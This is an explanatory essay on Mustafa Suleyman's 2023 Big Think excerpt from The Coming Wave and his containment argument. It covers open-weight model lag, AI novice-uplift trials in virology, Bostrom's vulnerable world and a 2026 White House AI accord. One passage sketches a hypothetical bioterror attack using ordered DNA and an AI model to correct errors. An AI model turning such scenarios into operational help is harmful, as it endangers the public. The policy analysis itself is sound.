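# Mustafa Suleyman on Big Think: The Coming Wave and the containment problem (2023)

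## What did Suleyman tell Big Think's audience in 2023?

Mustafa Suleyman is a British artificial intelligence (AI) entrepreneur who co-founded DeepMind, a leading AI company. In September 2023 he published *The Coming Wave*, a book about AI and synthetic biology, which uses tools that read, edit and write DNA to design and make new biological parts or organisms. He argues that societies must be able to contain these technologies, but that the history of technology suggests societies will fail to do so. Big Think, a media company that publishes interviews and essays for a general audience, ran an excerpt from the book that month.

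### The author, the book and the publisher

Suleyman, the son of a London taxi driver and a nurse, dropped out of Oxford to help start the Muslim Youth Helpline, a telephone counselling service, and later worked on human rights for the city of London, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Everyone will have their own AI soon*, a report on an October 2023 talk. In the summer of 2010 he founded DeepMind with two friends, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. *The Coming Wave*, by Suleyman and Bhaskar, says the company aimed to build a system that could imitate and eventually outperform all human cognitive abilities. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million. Suleyman later became Google's vice president for AI products and policy, and in 2022 he left to found Inflection AI with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan.

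Inflection's product was a chatbot called Pi, short for personal intelligence. The company promised it would be "a kind and supportive companion", according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). Suleyman was warning about AI while building it, and six months after the book came out he moved to Microsoft to run its consumer AI division.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, launched *The Coming Wave* in New York on 5 September 2023. The title page credits Suleyman "with Michael Bhaskar", a British writer and publisher who shares the copyright, but Suleyman is the sole narrator. The first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". These titles roughly outline the book's argument, and Suleyman writes that he wants nothing more than for someone to prove the first one wrong.

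Big Think was a slightly odd outlet for such a book, since the company says in *Our Mission* that it has no room for "doomers, cynics, or know-it-alls". *Our Mission* also gives its current audience as more than 20 million readers and viewers a month, with 8 million subscribers on YouTube. Its flagship is a series of long video interviews, but its *Mustafa Suleyman* page lists only the written excerpt. His spoken views on containment therefore have to come from interviews he gave elsewhere in the same weeks, chiefly to Axios and the American business programme Marketplace.

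Suleyman put the same text on his own website under the date 15 September 2023 and the headline *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* The passage offers no remedies, so it leaves the headline's question unanswered. It refers only to "this new wave of technologies", without naming AI or synthetic biology. Suleyman gave Big Think's readers a general claim about inventions, which he meant to apply to phonographs and refrigerators as much as to chatbots. His publisher ran the closing paragraphs again in May 2025 as *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave*.

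### From the phonograph to containment

Suleyman and Bhaskar (2023) begin by arguing that makers "quickly lose control over the path their inventions take". Alan Turing worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, and Gordon Moore foresaw the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but they write that neither man could have predicted social media or cyberattacks, let alone changed their course. Likewise, the builders of the atomic bomb could not stop a nuclear war decades later, just as Henry Ford could not stop a car accident.

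These examples conflate two kinds of failure. Turing lacked foresight, while Ford, like everyone else, could see that cars would crash but couldn't control the people driving them. Better forecasting would not solve Ford's problem. Only some power over the drivers or the cars would help, and containment, in Suleyman's sense, is that kind of power.

Foresight fails because an invention enters the real world, a complex system where each effect sets off others and people copy and adapt the original. Thomas Edison built the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and to help the blind. In Suleyman and Bhaskar's telling, he was horrified when most buyers wanted music. Johannes Gutenberg wanted to make money printing Bibles, but his press helped bring on the Reformation and the Scientific Revolution.

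Both stories are good evidence that uses are hard to predict, but weak evidence of danger. Recorded music did no obvious harm, and few people outside the sixteenth-century Catholic Church would have wanted the printing press contained. Suleyman and Bhaskar partly concede this when they write that containment would check unintended consequences "both good and bad". A power that could have stopped the Reformation by controlling printing could also have stopped modern science, and they don't weigh that loss in the excerpt.

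Refrigerators are a better example. Their makers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as coolants without knowing that the gases would damage the ozone layer, so the harm was both global and unintended. Suleyman and Bhaskar don't mention in the passage what happened next, which complicates the lesson. Decades after refrigerators had spread, governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs. This curbed the harm by replacing one component, and people kept their fridges.

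Suleyman and Bhaskar then discuss "revenge effects", a term the historian Edward Tenner popularized in the 1990s. A revenge effect undermines the purpose of a technology, whereas an ordinary side effect, like that of CFCs, is unrelated to it. Doctors prescribe opioids to relieve suffering, and patients become dependent on them. Antibiotics kill bacteria, but overuse makes them less effective. Spaceflight puts satellites into orbit, and their debris now endangers spaceflight. Suleyman and Bhaskar infer from such cases that "any technology is capable of going wrong", often in ways that defeat its purpose.

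Other writers have drawn a milder lesson from the same idea. *When Technology Takes Revenge*, an essay on the decision-making website Farnam Street, recommends seeing technology as part of a complex system to avoid harmful surprises. Suleyman also wants people to think ahead, but he wants them to be able to slow or stop a technology when foresight fails.

Suleyman argues that the need for a brake grows because harm increases with a tool's power and the number of people who have it. As a technology proliferates (spreads to more people as it becomes cheaper and easier to use), more users adapt it in ways that no one can follow. Opioids, antibiotics and satellites fit this pattern because the damage comes from the amount of ordinary use. Elsewhere in the book, Suleyman and Bhaskar also fear the harm a single user could do. They describe a seminar at which a professor argued that one person with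 a DNA synthesiser, a benchtop machine that prints strands of DNA, could make a pathogen capable of killing a billion people. In that case, the number of users matters because it raises the chance that one of them is malicious. The remedies differ too, because halving the overuse of antibiotics counts as a success but stopping only half of all would-be mass murderers does not.

Harm also doesn't always rise with power and reach. Aircraft are far more powerful than they were in 1930, and vastly more people fly in them, yet Suleyman himself told Axios that today's aircraft are "unbelievably safe". The excerpt supports the narrower claim that potential harm grows, and whether actual harm follows depends on what people do about it.

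If makers lose control of a technology, and its effects are hard to foresee and sometimes bad, then societies need a way to respond to trouble. This does not show that they need to be able to shut the technology down. Responding late was good enough for CFCs because the damage built up slowly. The stronger conclusion requires harms that come too fast, or last too long, for anyone to repair them afterwards. Suleyman believes AI and synthetic biology bring such harms because of four features he discusses elsewhere in the book, but the part Big Think published does not include that argument.

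The excerpt ends with responsibility. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that technologists may be unable to control the final results of their work, but that decisions "at the source" still shape outcomes, and people should try to predict consequences even when prediction is difficult. This is in tension with the book's glossary, where they call the impacts of technology "impossible to predict or control". The two claims can be partly reconciled, because an engineer can fit an off switch without knowing which accident will require it.

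### What it would mean to contain a technology

The excerpt defines containment as a general power to control, limit and, "if need be, close down" technologies, whether they are still in development or already in use. In some circumstances, it includes the ability to keep a technology from spreading in the first place. The glossary's definition is slightly softer, listing monitoring first and ending with "potentially even close down".

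Suleyman defined containment in Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), a 7 September interview with the journalist Lily Jamali. He said people should always be able to slow a technology down or "potentially even completely stop" it, at any stage of its development or use. He called this a simple and reasonable idea.

Both the written and spoken versions describe containment as an ability, which its holders might never use. Suleyman was not asking anyone to stop AI in 2023. In the book he calls moratoriums unlikely and thinks they are dangerous in themselves, because societies that stop innovating tend to become unstable. But the two versions differ in emphasis. The written one starts with control and limits, which cover most of what governments ordinarily do to an industry, and reserves closing down for when it is needed. On Marketplace he first defined containment in terms of slowing and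 stopping, then spoke more loosely of "control and oversight".

The emphasis matters because stopping a technology is much harder than regulating it. A regulator sets conditions on how people make, sell or use a technology. It can partly succeed even if some people cheat, and it can confine itself to firms within its own borders. To stop a technology altogether, an authority would have to know everyone who has it, have power over all of them, and deal with the copies and know-how that remain. Such an attempt mostly either works or fails, because a single country or company that refuses is enough to defeat it.

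Suleyman thought regulation fell short. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, a companion essay from the same month, he used the European Union's draft AI Act to illustrate "the inherent problems with regulation", though he called it one of the most ambitious attempts so far. He wrote that critics were attacking the draft from all sides, some because it concerned technology that did not exist yet and others because it was not forward-looking enough.

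Yet when interviewers wanted an example of containment, he cited regulation. He told Axios that aviation had succeeded through "an extremely strict licensing regime", and said that governments should license powerful AI systems too. Licensing does let regulators stop particular products. In 2019 regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, and the airlines complied within days. This was possible because airliners are large, registered and few, and only a handful of companies make them. No regulator can stop aviation as a whole, and none has needed to. In the talk that UC Santa Barbara reported, he set an even lower standard, naming "red teaming", in which testers attack a new AI model to find its weaknesses, as the current model for containment. Red teaming may show a developer that an AI model is unsafe, but it doesn't give anyone the means to withdraw it.

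By the autumn of 2023, Suleyman was using "containment" to mean the power to halt any technology, a licensing system, and a test that a company runs on its own product. Using the word so broadly made his position easier to defend than it should have been. Someone who doubts that the world can stop AI may still think it can license AI, but successful licensing would not show that the world can halt any technology.

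Open-weight models show how much the two can differ. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. A government may still fine a company that misuses the model, but it cannot recall the files. Suleyman told the political scientist Ian Bremmer in *The Rise of Digital People*, a filmed conversation from his time at Inflection, that misuse would become harder "to contain and to moderate" as more models became available in open source. He sounded more relaxed when he told Axios that AI depends on chips and fibre-optic cables, and that even for a completely open-source model the internet is "quite a well-policed environment". Such policing might limit misuse, which would count as containment in the licensing sense, though the files would stay in circulation. But only 19 per cent of the 213 AI experts whom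 the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed for Axios were confident that humans would stay in control of AI.

Suleyman told Axios, "I don't think there's any real harm at this stage", but said he would rather governments acted too early, and slowed some innovation, than too late. The historical record alarmed him. He told Marketplace that he had set out to write a more positive book but changed his mind during the research, because he found so few cases in which people had said no to a technology. When Jamali suggested that he seemed to argue for containment while also arguing that it was, to some extent, impossible, he replied, "Yes, exactly." He said that inventions from the hand axe to electricity had become cheaper and easier to use until everybody had them, and wondered whether this was "some kind of law of technology".

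## Why does he think AI and synthetic biology are so hard to contain?

The "law of technology" that Suleyman suspected is the first premise of a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost every important technology so far has become cheaper and easier to use, and has then spread widely.
2. AI and synthetic biology have four features that make them harder to hold back than earlier technologies.
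3. Governments, companies and scientists have strong reasons to go on developing them, whatever regulators do.
4. Containment therefore looks impossible.
5. Without containment, these technologies will sooner or later lead to a catastrophe or a dystopia, so containment must be possible.

The first three claims support the fourth, at least as a judgement of what is likely. The last step doesn't follow, because needing something doesn't make it available. Suleyman and Bhaskar close their opening chapter by writing that containment is not possible "on the face of it", but that it must be, "for all our sakes". The second statement gives a reason to want containment, and "must" makes more sense as an expression of resolve. Suleyman came close to saying so in an interview with Heuer (2024) in *AI and society*, where he called containment "almost impossible in many respects" but thought people needed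 to keep going.

Trying to contain a technology can be reasonable even when success is unlikely. If failure would be catastrophic, a small chance of avoiding it justifies a lot of effort, provided the effort doesn't do comparable harm. Suleyman isn't sure that condition would be met, because he fears that governments could build surveillance states in the name of safety. The chance of success also has to be greater than zero, which is hard to reconcile with talk of a law. Suleyman told Heuer that technology "has never been contained", and if that were true without exception, there would be little reason to try again. In the book he writes only of "almost every" foundational technology, and the exceptions are his best evidence that trying isn't futile.

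### The four features

Suleyman and Bhaskar call the features asymmetry, hyper-evolution, omni-use and autonomy.

Asymmetry means that a few people can gain the power to harm a great many. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in its biological weapons programme, but the DNA synthesiser in the seminar story costs a few tens of thousands of dollars, and Suleyman and Bhaskar write that anyone with graduate-level training in biology, or even a keen amateur who learns online, could use one. Josty (2024), in *The 21st century's greatest dilemma*, a review of the book, takes asymmetry to mean the advantage of companies that have the new tools over those that don't. That is nearly the opposite, though Suleyman expects the coming wave, his name for the cluster of technologies led by AI and synthetic biology, to create vast new enterprises as well as empower small groups. The small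 groups are the main reason containment is harder, since a handful of giant companies would be easier to watch.

Hyper-evolution is very fast improvement, usually with falling prices. Suleyman told Heuer that the cost of sequencing, or reading, a human genome fell from more than a billion dollars to a couple of hundred in the twenty years to 2024. This exaggerates the fall a little, because the larger figure reflects the cost of doing it for the first time. Making a pathogen also requires writing DNA, and the price of writing has fallen much more slowly than the price of reading. Still, rules that take years to agree on struggle to keep up with tools that change in months. A reviewer for NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, adds that falling costs drive innovation at least as much as scientific breakthroughs do, and magnify all four features.

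Omni-use means that one tool serves many purposes. The same language model can plan a lesson, fix a computer program or explain how a virus works, and people who develop vaccines and gene therapies use laboratory methods for building viruses. A government can ban a nerve agent without depriving anyone of much, but banning a general-purpose tool removes its benefits along with its harms. The alternative is to police what people do with the tool, which means watching far more people.

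An autonomous technology acts without a person approving each step. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of research, describes systems built on language models that plan and carry out physical experiments by themselves. Living things are autonomous in a cruder way, because a microbe keeps copying itself after someone releases it. Earlier tools mostly stopped working when people stopped using them, so controlling the users was enough.

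Most of these features have appeared individually in earlier technologies, although Suleyman and Bhaskar describe them as unique to the coming wave. Electricity has endless uses, computer chips improved exponentially for half a century, and guns let peasants kill knights. The combination does seem new, as does the degree of autonomy.

### The incentives to keep going

AI and synthetic biology are also hard to contain because states, companies, and scientists have incentives to pursue them. The first incentive Suleyman and Bhaskar list is rivalry between states. Each government might prefer that everyone hold back, but none wants to do so alone while a rival pulls ahead, so all press on. Companies face the same problem, with profits at stake. Scientists publish their methods because their careers and fields depend on it, and nobody can take back a method once others have read it.

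People also build these technologies for good reasons. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the maker of the Firefox browser, mentions a broadcaster in New Zealand that makes speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who use a model on their phones to diagnose cassava disease. A general halt would hurt them along with everyone else. Suleyman thinks the world needs AI and synthetic biology for clean energy and medicine. Mozilla, which has an interest in open software, also reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, as Suleyman would have predicted.

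But incentives don't always favour the spread of a technology. Governments and new products can change them, as happened with nuclear weapons and CFCs.

### Two technologies that the world partly contained

The premise that important technologies always spread is partly true by selection, because people seldom call a technology important unless it has spread. It also depends on how broadly one defines "containment", which Josty stretches to cover speed limits and stop signs. Nuclear weapons and CFCs are harder tests, because governments tried to limit who could have nuclear weapons and to get rid of CFCs.

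Nuclear weapons are the one containment success that Suleyman and Bhaskar cite, and they consider it precarious because of the many near misses. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, and South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, expensive plants that inspectors can visit and satellites can often see. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, relies on the scarcity of these materials. American protection also helped limit the spread by giving West Germany and Japan something of a substitute for their own bombs. The near misses mostly involved countries that already had the weapons, so they are stronger evidence that keeping a nuclear arsenal is dangerous than that limits on its spread have failed.

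CFCs were made from ordinary raw materials, but a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's supply, so governments knew whom to regulate. DuPont, the largest, had resisted controls but came to support them as substitutes became feasible. The Montreal Protocol also barred trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to convert their factories. Around 2013, factories in eastern China began making one of the banned gases again, but scientists noticed the rise in the atmosphere, and emissions fell after the authorities cracked down. The ozone layer could absorb a lapse of that size, but the harm from even one lapse with an engineered virus might be impossible to absorb.

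Some technologies have been contained, so it is wrong to say that none ever has been, though the claim that "almost every" technology has escaped containment still holds. The exceptions are reassuring only to the extent that AI and synthetic biology share the conditions that made containment possible.

AI is somewhat easier to contain before a developer publishes a model, because training one of the best models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make and few can afford. Once the model is published, anyone with a hard drive can copy it. AI also has no obvious substitute, as CFCs did, because much of the information about viruses in a model would help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker.

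Materials seem harder to control in synthetic biology than in AI, since many of the supplies are cheap and organisms multiply. Skill is scarcer, especially what biologists often call "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how that people pick up at the bench and cannot easily get from a text. Containment therefore depends largely on how long the owners of scarce computing power can keep an AI capability to themselves, and on how far AI can make up for missing laboratory skill.

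### How quickly AI abilities spread

Computing power is very unevenly distributed. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If AI progress depended only on computing power, the leading American companies would be far ahead of everyone else.

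The best closed models are months ahead of the best open-weight ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared each major open-weight model with the closed models already released, and counted the days since a closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 by 130.

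Other measures show a similar lag. Epoch AI used its own capabilities index to put the average at four months since January 2026. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The lag is somewhat longer for cyber skills, which matter more for misuse. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the leading open-weight model with the closed ones in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). All these comparisons may understate the top companies' lead because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

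Developers can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which it can collect as a customer. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* An unnamed American official told Reuters, for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

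A lead of three to seven months is short, but it has some value because a software company can use that time to fix the flaws that a new model can find. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also notes in a post about safety testing that a company can still tighten the safeguards on a closed model if a test reveals a danger after release. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models altogether.

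Releases also make later releases easier to defend. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial comparing a version of its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already public, to see which would better help a novice plan the recreation of a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither gave material help, though the trial was too small for a statistically significant result. The comparison is sensible for a single company, because a model that adds nothing to what people can already download adds little risk. But when the whole industry reasons this way, one reckless release lowers the safety standard for every later one.

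Suleyman's claim about speed holds up well for AI. His claim is weaker if he means that nobody could slow the process, because the open-weight models near the frontier come from a few developers with a great deal of computing power. In principle, a government could regulate those developers, as governments once regulated the makers of CFCs, but it would have to act before they published their models.

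### Can AI turn a novice into a virologist?

The professor in Suleyman's seminar said that a lone attacker needed only motivation. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest and longest controlled trial of whether large language models (LLMs) give novices the necessary skill. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

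Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. The models did seem to help with smaller steps. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks and generally got further before they stopped, though the difference on any single task was not statistically significant across all participants. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

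This counts against the idea that motivation is enough. The participants had free equipment, hours of paid time and unlimited attempts, and 94 per cent still failed to complete the core tasks. But with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also didn't test people with graduate training, whom Suleyman and Bhaskar had mentioned first, or whether anyone could carry out the whole process, which would be harder than doing the tasks separately.

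The result surprised most of the specialists and professional forecasters who had made predictions, and several lowered their risk estimates somewhat, according to a co-author of the trial who wrote the post for METR. The co-author also warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in the world, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it well. For instance, two in five of those with language models never uploaded an image, although a picture might have helped a model identify what was going wrong.

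Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to study a planning step that required no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people with language models as making the right choices, but only 12 of them succeeded at that task, so poor manual skill seemed to be the obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had worked from a sound plan. The models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Part of the barrier that looked like tacit knowledge in 2025 was therefore a fault in the models that developers can fix, and nobody yet knows how much of the barrier will remain.

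The barrier to computer-based work is already low. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models could outperform both experts and people with only the internet. Their answers were 4.16 times as accurate as those of the internet group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares this figure with the much weaker laboratory result. For now, AI spreads biological knowledge much faster than the ability to use it, and Suleyman's argument about asymmetry depends on the spread of both.

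### Does he exaggerate the danger?

The most serious published criticism is that Suleyman overstates the threat from both technologies. Suleyman and Bhaskar anticipated this criticism, and they list the objections that change is more gradual than they suggest, that societies cope with crises better than they fear, and that earlier prophets of doom were wrong.

Their main reply is that people, and elites above all, suffer from "pessimism aversion", a tendency to dismiss stories that seem too gloomy. Suleyman describes telling a room of technology leaders, a few years after he founded DeepMind, that AI could put large numbers of people out of work and that "the pitchforks are coming" for its makers. They stared back blankly. The audience at the seminar on DNA synthesisers squirmed and then insisted that such diseases must be hard to make.

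Pessimism aversion may well be real, but it is a poor answer to a critic. People who hate bad news will reject a false alarm as readily as a true one, so their discomfort doesn't show whether the alarm is true. The seminar audience also had a point, because such work is hard for novices. The trial in Massachusetts confirmed a few years later that this holds even when novices have AI to advise them.

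Suleyman has a better reply elsewhere in the same chapter, where he and Bhaskar write that the likelihood of each disaster "may be small, but the possible consequences are huge". A good record so far does little to refute that, because a rare catastrophe would be absent from most of the record anyway. This reply works without a law of technology or a claim that containment is nearly impossible, but it does require some idea of how small the likelihood is, because a one-in-ten risk justifies different precautions from a one-in-a-million risk. Trials like the one in Massachusetts are among the few ways to find out. That trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The post for METR proposes repeating such trials about twice a year.

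## What is the narrow path between catastrophe and dystopia, and could his remedies keep to it?

Nobody yet knows how much AI will help a novice make a dangerous virus, but governments may act before anyone finds out, and Suleyman fears what they might do. He discussed the problem on stage in September 2023 with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*. *Are We Prepared for the AI Revolution?*, an account of the event by its organiser, Intelligence Squared, suggests there may be a narrow path between harms from unregulated AI and "overbearing surveillance from the state". In the book, Suleyman and Bhaskar call these two dangers catastrophe and dystopia, and write that societies will have to walk the path between them forever.

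### How guarding against one danger invites the other

The dilemma starts with the power of a few people to harm many. If thousands of people own a tool that could kill millions, and almost all of them are harmless, a government can't tell in advance whom to stop, so it has a reason to watch everyone. AI makes that practical, because software can read more messages and follow more faces than any police force could. Suleyman told Axios that AI would help autocratic governments "turbocharge surveillance". People who had just lived through an attack might accept the same surveillance from a democratic government.

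Refusing the technology altogether would lead to the stagnation that Suleyman also fears, because, according to Gervet's notes on the book, a static society cannot invent solutions to its problems. But he does want people to refuse some things, and Center for Humane Technology's *Mustafa Suleyman Says We Need to Contain AI* (2023), a podcast summary, describes containment as partly "collectively saying no to certain forms of progress".

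A small group could order DNA from several suppliers, use an AI model to correct its mistakes, and release a contagious virus in an airport. If nobody had checked the orders, the authorities would learn of the attack when the hospitals filled, and by then the virus would have reached other countries. Millions of people might die, and other would-be attackers would learn that the method works.

A government determined to prevent this might license every DNA synthesiser, search people's conversations with chatbots for questions about viruses, and track everyone's movements so that it could trace an outbreak quickly. Each measure has a sensible purpose, but together they would give the government a record of what its citizens read, ask and do, which it could use against its critics. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some authorities used tracking systems for other purposes on a smaller scale. In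 June 2022 officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the health codes of more than a thousand people red to stop them protesting about frozen bank deposits. Singapore's government had promised to use data from its tracing app only for tracing, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could have it for criminal investigations. After an outcry, parliament limited this to serious crimes.

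Banning DNA synthesis altogether would hamper the attackers, but also the people trying to stop the virus. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days, using a genetic sequence that Chinese scientists had posted online.

A society could suffer both catastrophe and dystopia, or avoid both. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. Its enormous power over its citizens helped it hide the accident but didn't prevent it. A society could also get by with some damaging attacks and some intrusive laws, as most countries have done with terrorism.

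Some protections reduce the risk of catastrophe without adding much to the risk of dystopia. DNA suppliers can check orders against the sequences of known pathogens, which monitors materials more than people. Cities can test sewage for new viruses without identifying anyone, and good ventilation protects people no matter who the attacker is. In his companion essay, Suleyman distinguishes technologies that favour offence, like the German V-2 missile, from those that favour defence, like radar, and recommends steering development towards defence. This may be his most useful idea for staying on the narrow path, because a society that can withstand an attack has less reason to spy on everyone. But defences work best against threats that someone has foreseen, and governments tend to cut funding for them in years without a crisis.

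Where a government does need more power, much depends on who can check it. Suleyman said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2023 that a "shackled Leviathan" does a good job of restraining chaotic new powers. The phrase comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty needs a strong state and a society strong enough to hold it to account. On this view, a government checked by courts and a free press could safely have powers that would be dangerous without those checks, so the narrow path isn't a midpoint between too little control and too much.

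### Bostrom's more drastic answer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a similar dilemma in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb by heating sand in a microwave oven. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, no city would survive for long.

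Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps advancing, civilisation will at some point almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no world authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few will want to cause destruction. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. The billion deaths that the professor imagined in Suleyman's seminar would come close.

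Bostrom therefore considers very effective policing, including a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that records their surroundings, and software alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He doesn't propose building it now, and he warns that even preparing it would be risky because a tyrant might take it over. But he sees global surveillance as a possible solution, whereas Suleyman sees it as one of the two disasters.

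Suleyman and Bostrom differ mainly over how perfect prevention has to be. If a single failure would end civilisation, ordinary policing under the law is not enough, and the narrow path may not exist. Imperfect measures are worth having if attacks are hard to carry out and societies can limit the damage, and Bostrom's panopticon would then sacrifice far too much for the safety it adds. The Massachusetts laboratory trial suggests that making a virus was still far harder in 2025 than heating sand, which supports Suleyman's view for now. Bostrom's argument will become harder to reject if AI removes the need for laboratory skill.

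### The ten steps

Suleyman and Bhaskar end their book with ten steps towards containment. They picture the steps as concentric circles, starting with the few people who build the technology and widening to the public.

| Who must act | Step | What the book proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Technical safety | An "Apollo program" of safety research, and reliable off switches |
| Developers and outside testers | Audits | Independent checks that safety measures work |
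| Those who control scarce inputs | Choke points | Limits on inputs such as advanced chips, to buy time |
| Critics | Makers | Helping to build the technology instead of only writing about it |
| Companies | Businesses | New kinds of company that balance profit with a social purpose |
| Governments | Government | In-house expertise, licences for powerful systems, and a tax on automation |
| International alliances | Alliances | A treaty comparable to those on nuclear weapons |
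| Researchers and engineers | Culture | Open sharing of failures |
| The public | Movements | Popular pressure on everyone above |
| Everyone | Coherence | Making the steps reinforce one another |

Some proposals are fairly specific, such as setting aside perhaps 20 per cent of the research at leading organisations for safety and screening all synthetic DNA, both mentioned in Gervet's notes. Others, such as balancing profit with purpose, are closer to aspirations. Most of the steps restrain the makers and users of technology, and few restrain governments. This is odd, because Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the misuse of centralised power was "equally bad". But he had just called the proliferation of power the "primary threat" to the nation-state, and the steps mostly address that threat.

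When Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, asked which commitments should become law for all the major AI companies, Suleyman named three. Companies should have to disclose the size of their latest models, and there should be rules against models that coach people in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Nobody should use AI models for electioneering, so a chatbot shouldn't even explain the difference between two candidates. He admitted this would remove some useful information, but said he would "rather just take it all off the table". He knew people could get around such a rule with open models, but hoped it would at least make the practice harder and more taboo.

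By December 2026 governments had tried versions of three of his remedies: outside audits, licensing and chip controls. The results are better evidence of whether his remedies could work than the list itself.

### Outside audits

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that developers should monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team and then an independent auditor check those controls, and report to an independent committee of the board. These measures cover Suleyman's second step and part of his demand about weapons.

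The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

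None of this is law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Neither Amazon nor Suleyman's employer, Microsoft, signed, although Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the text. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called big tech's self-regulation "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Londono (2026), in the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier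 AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes a route to self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions open.

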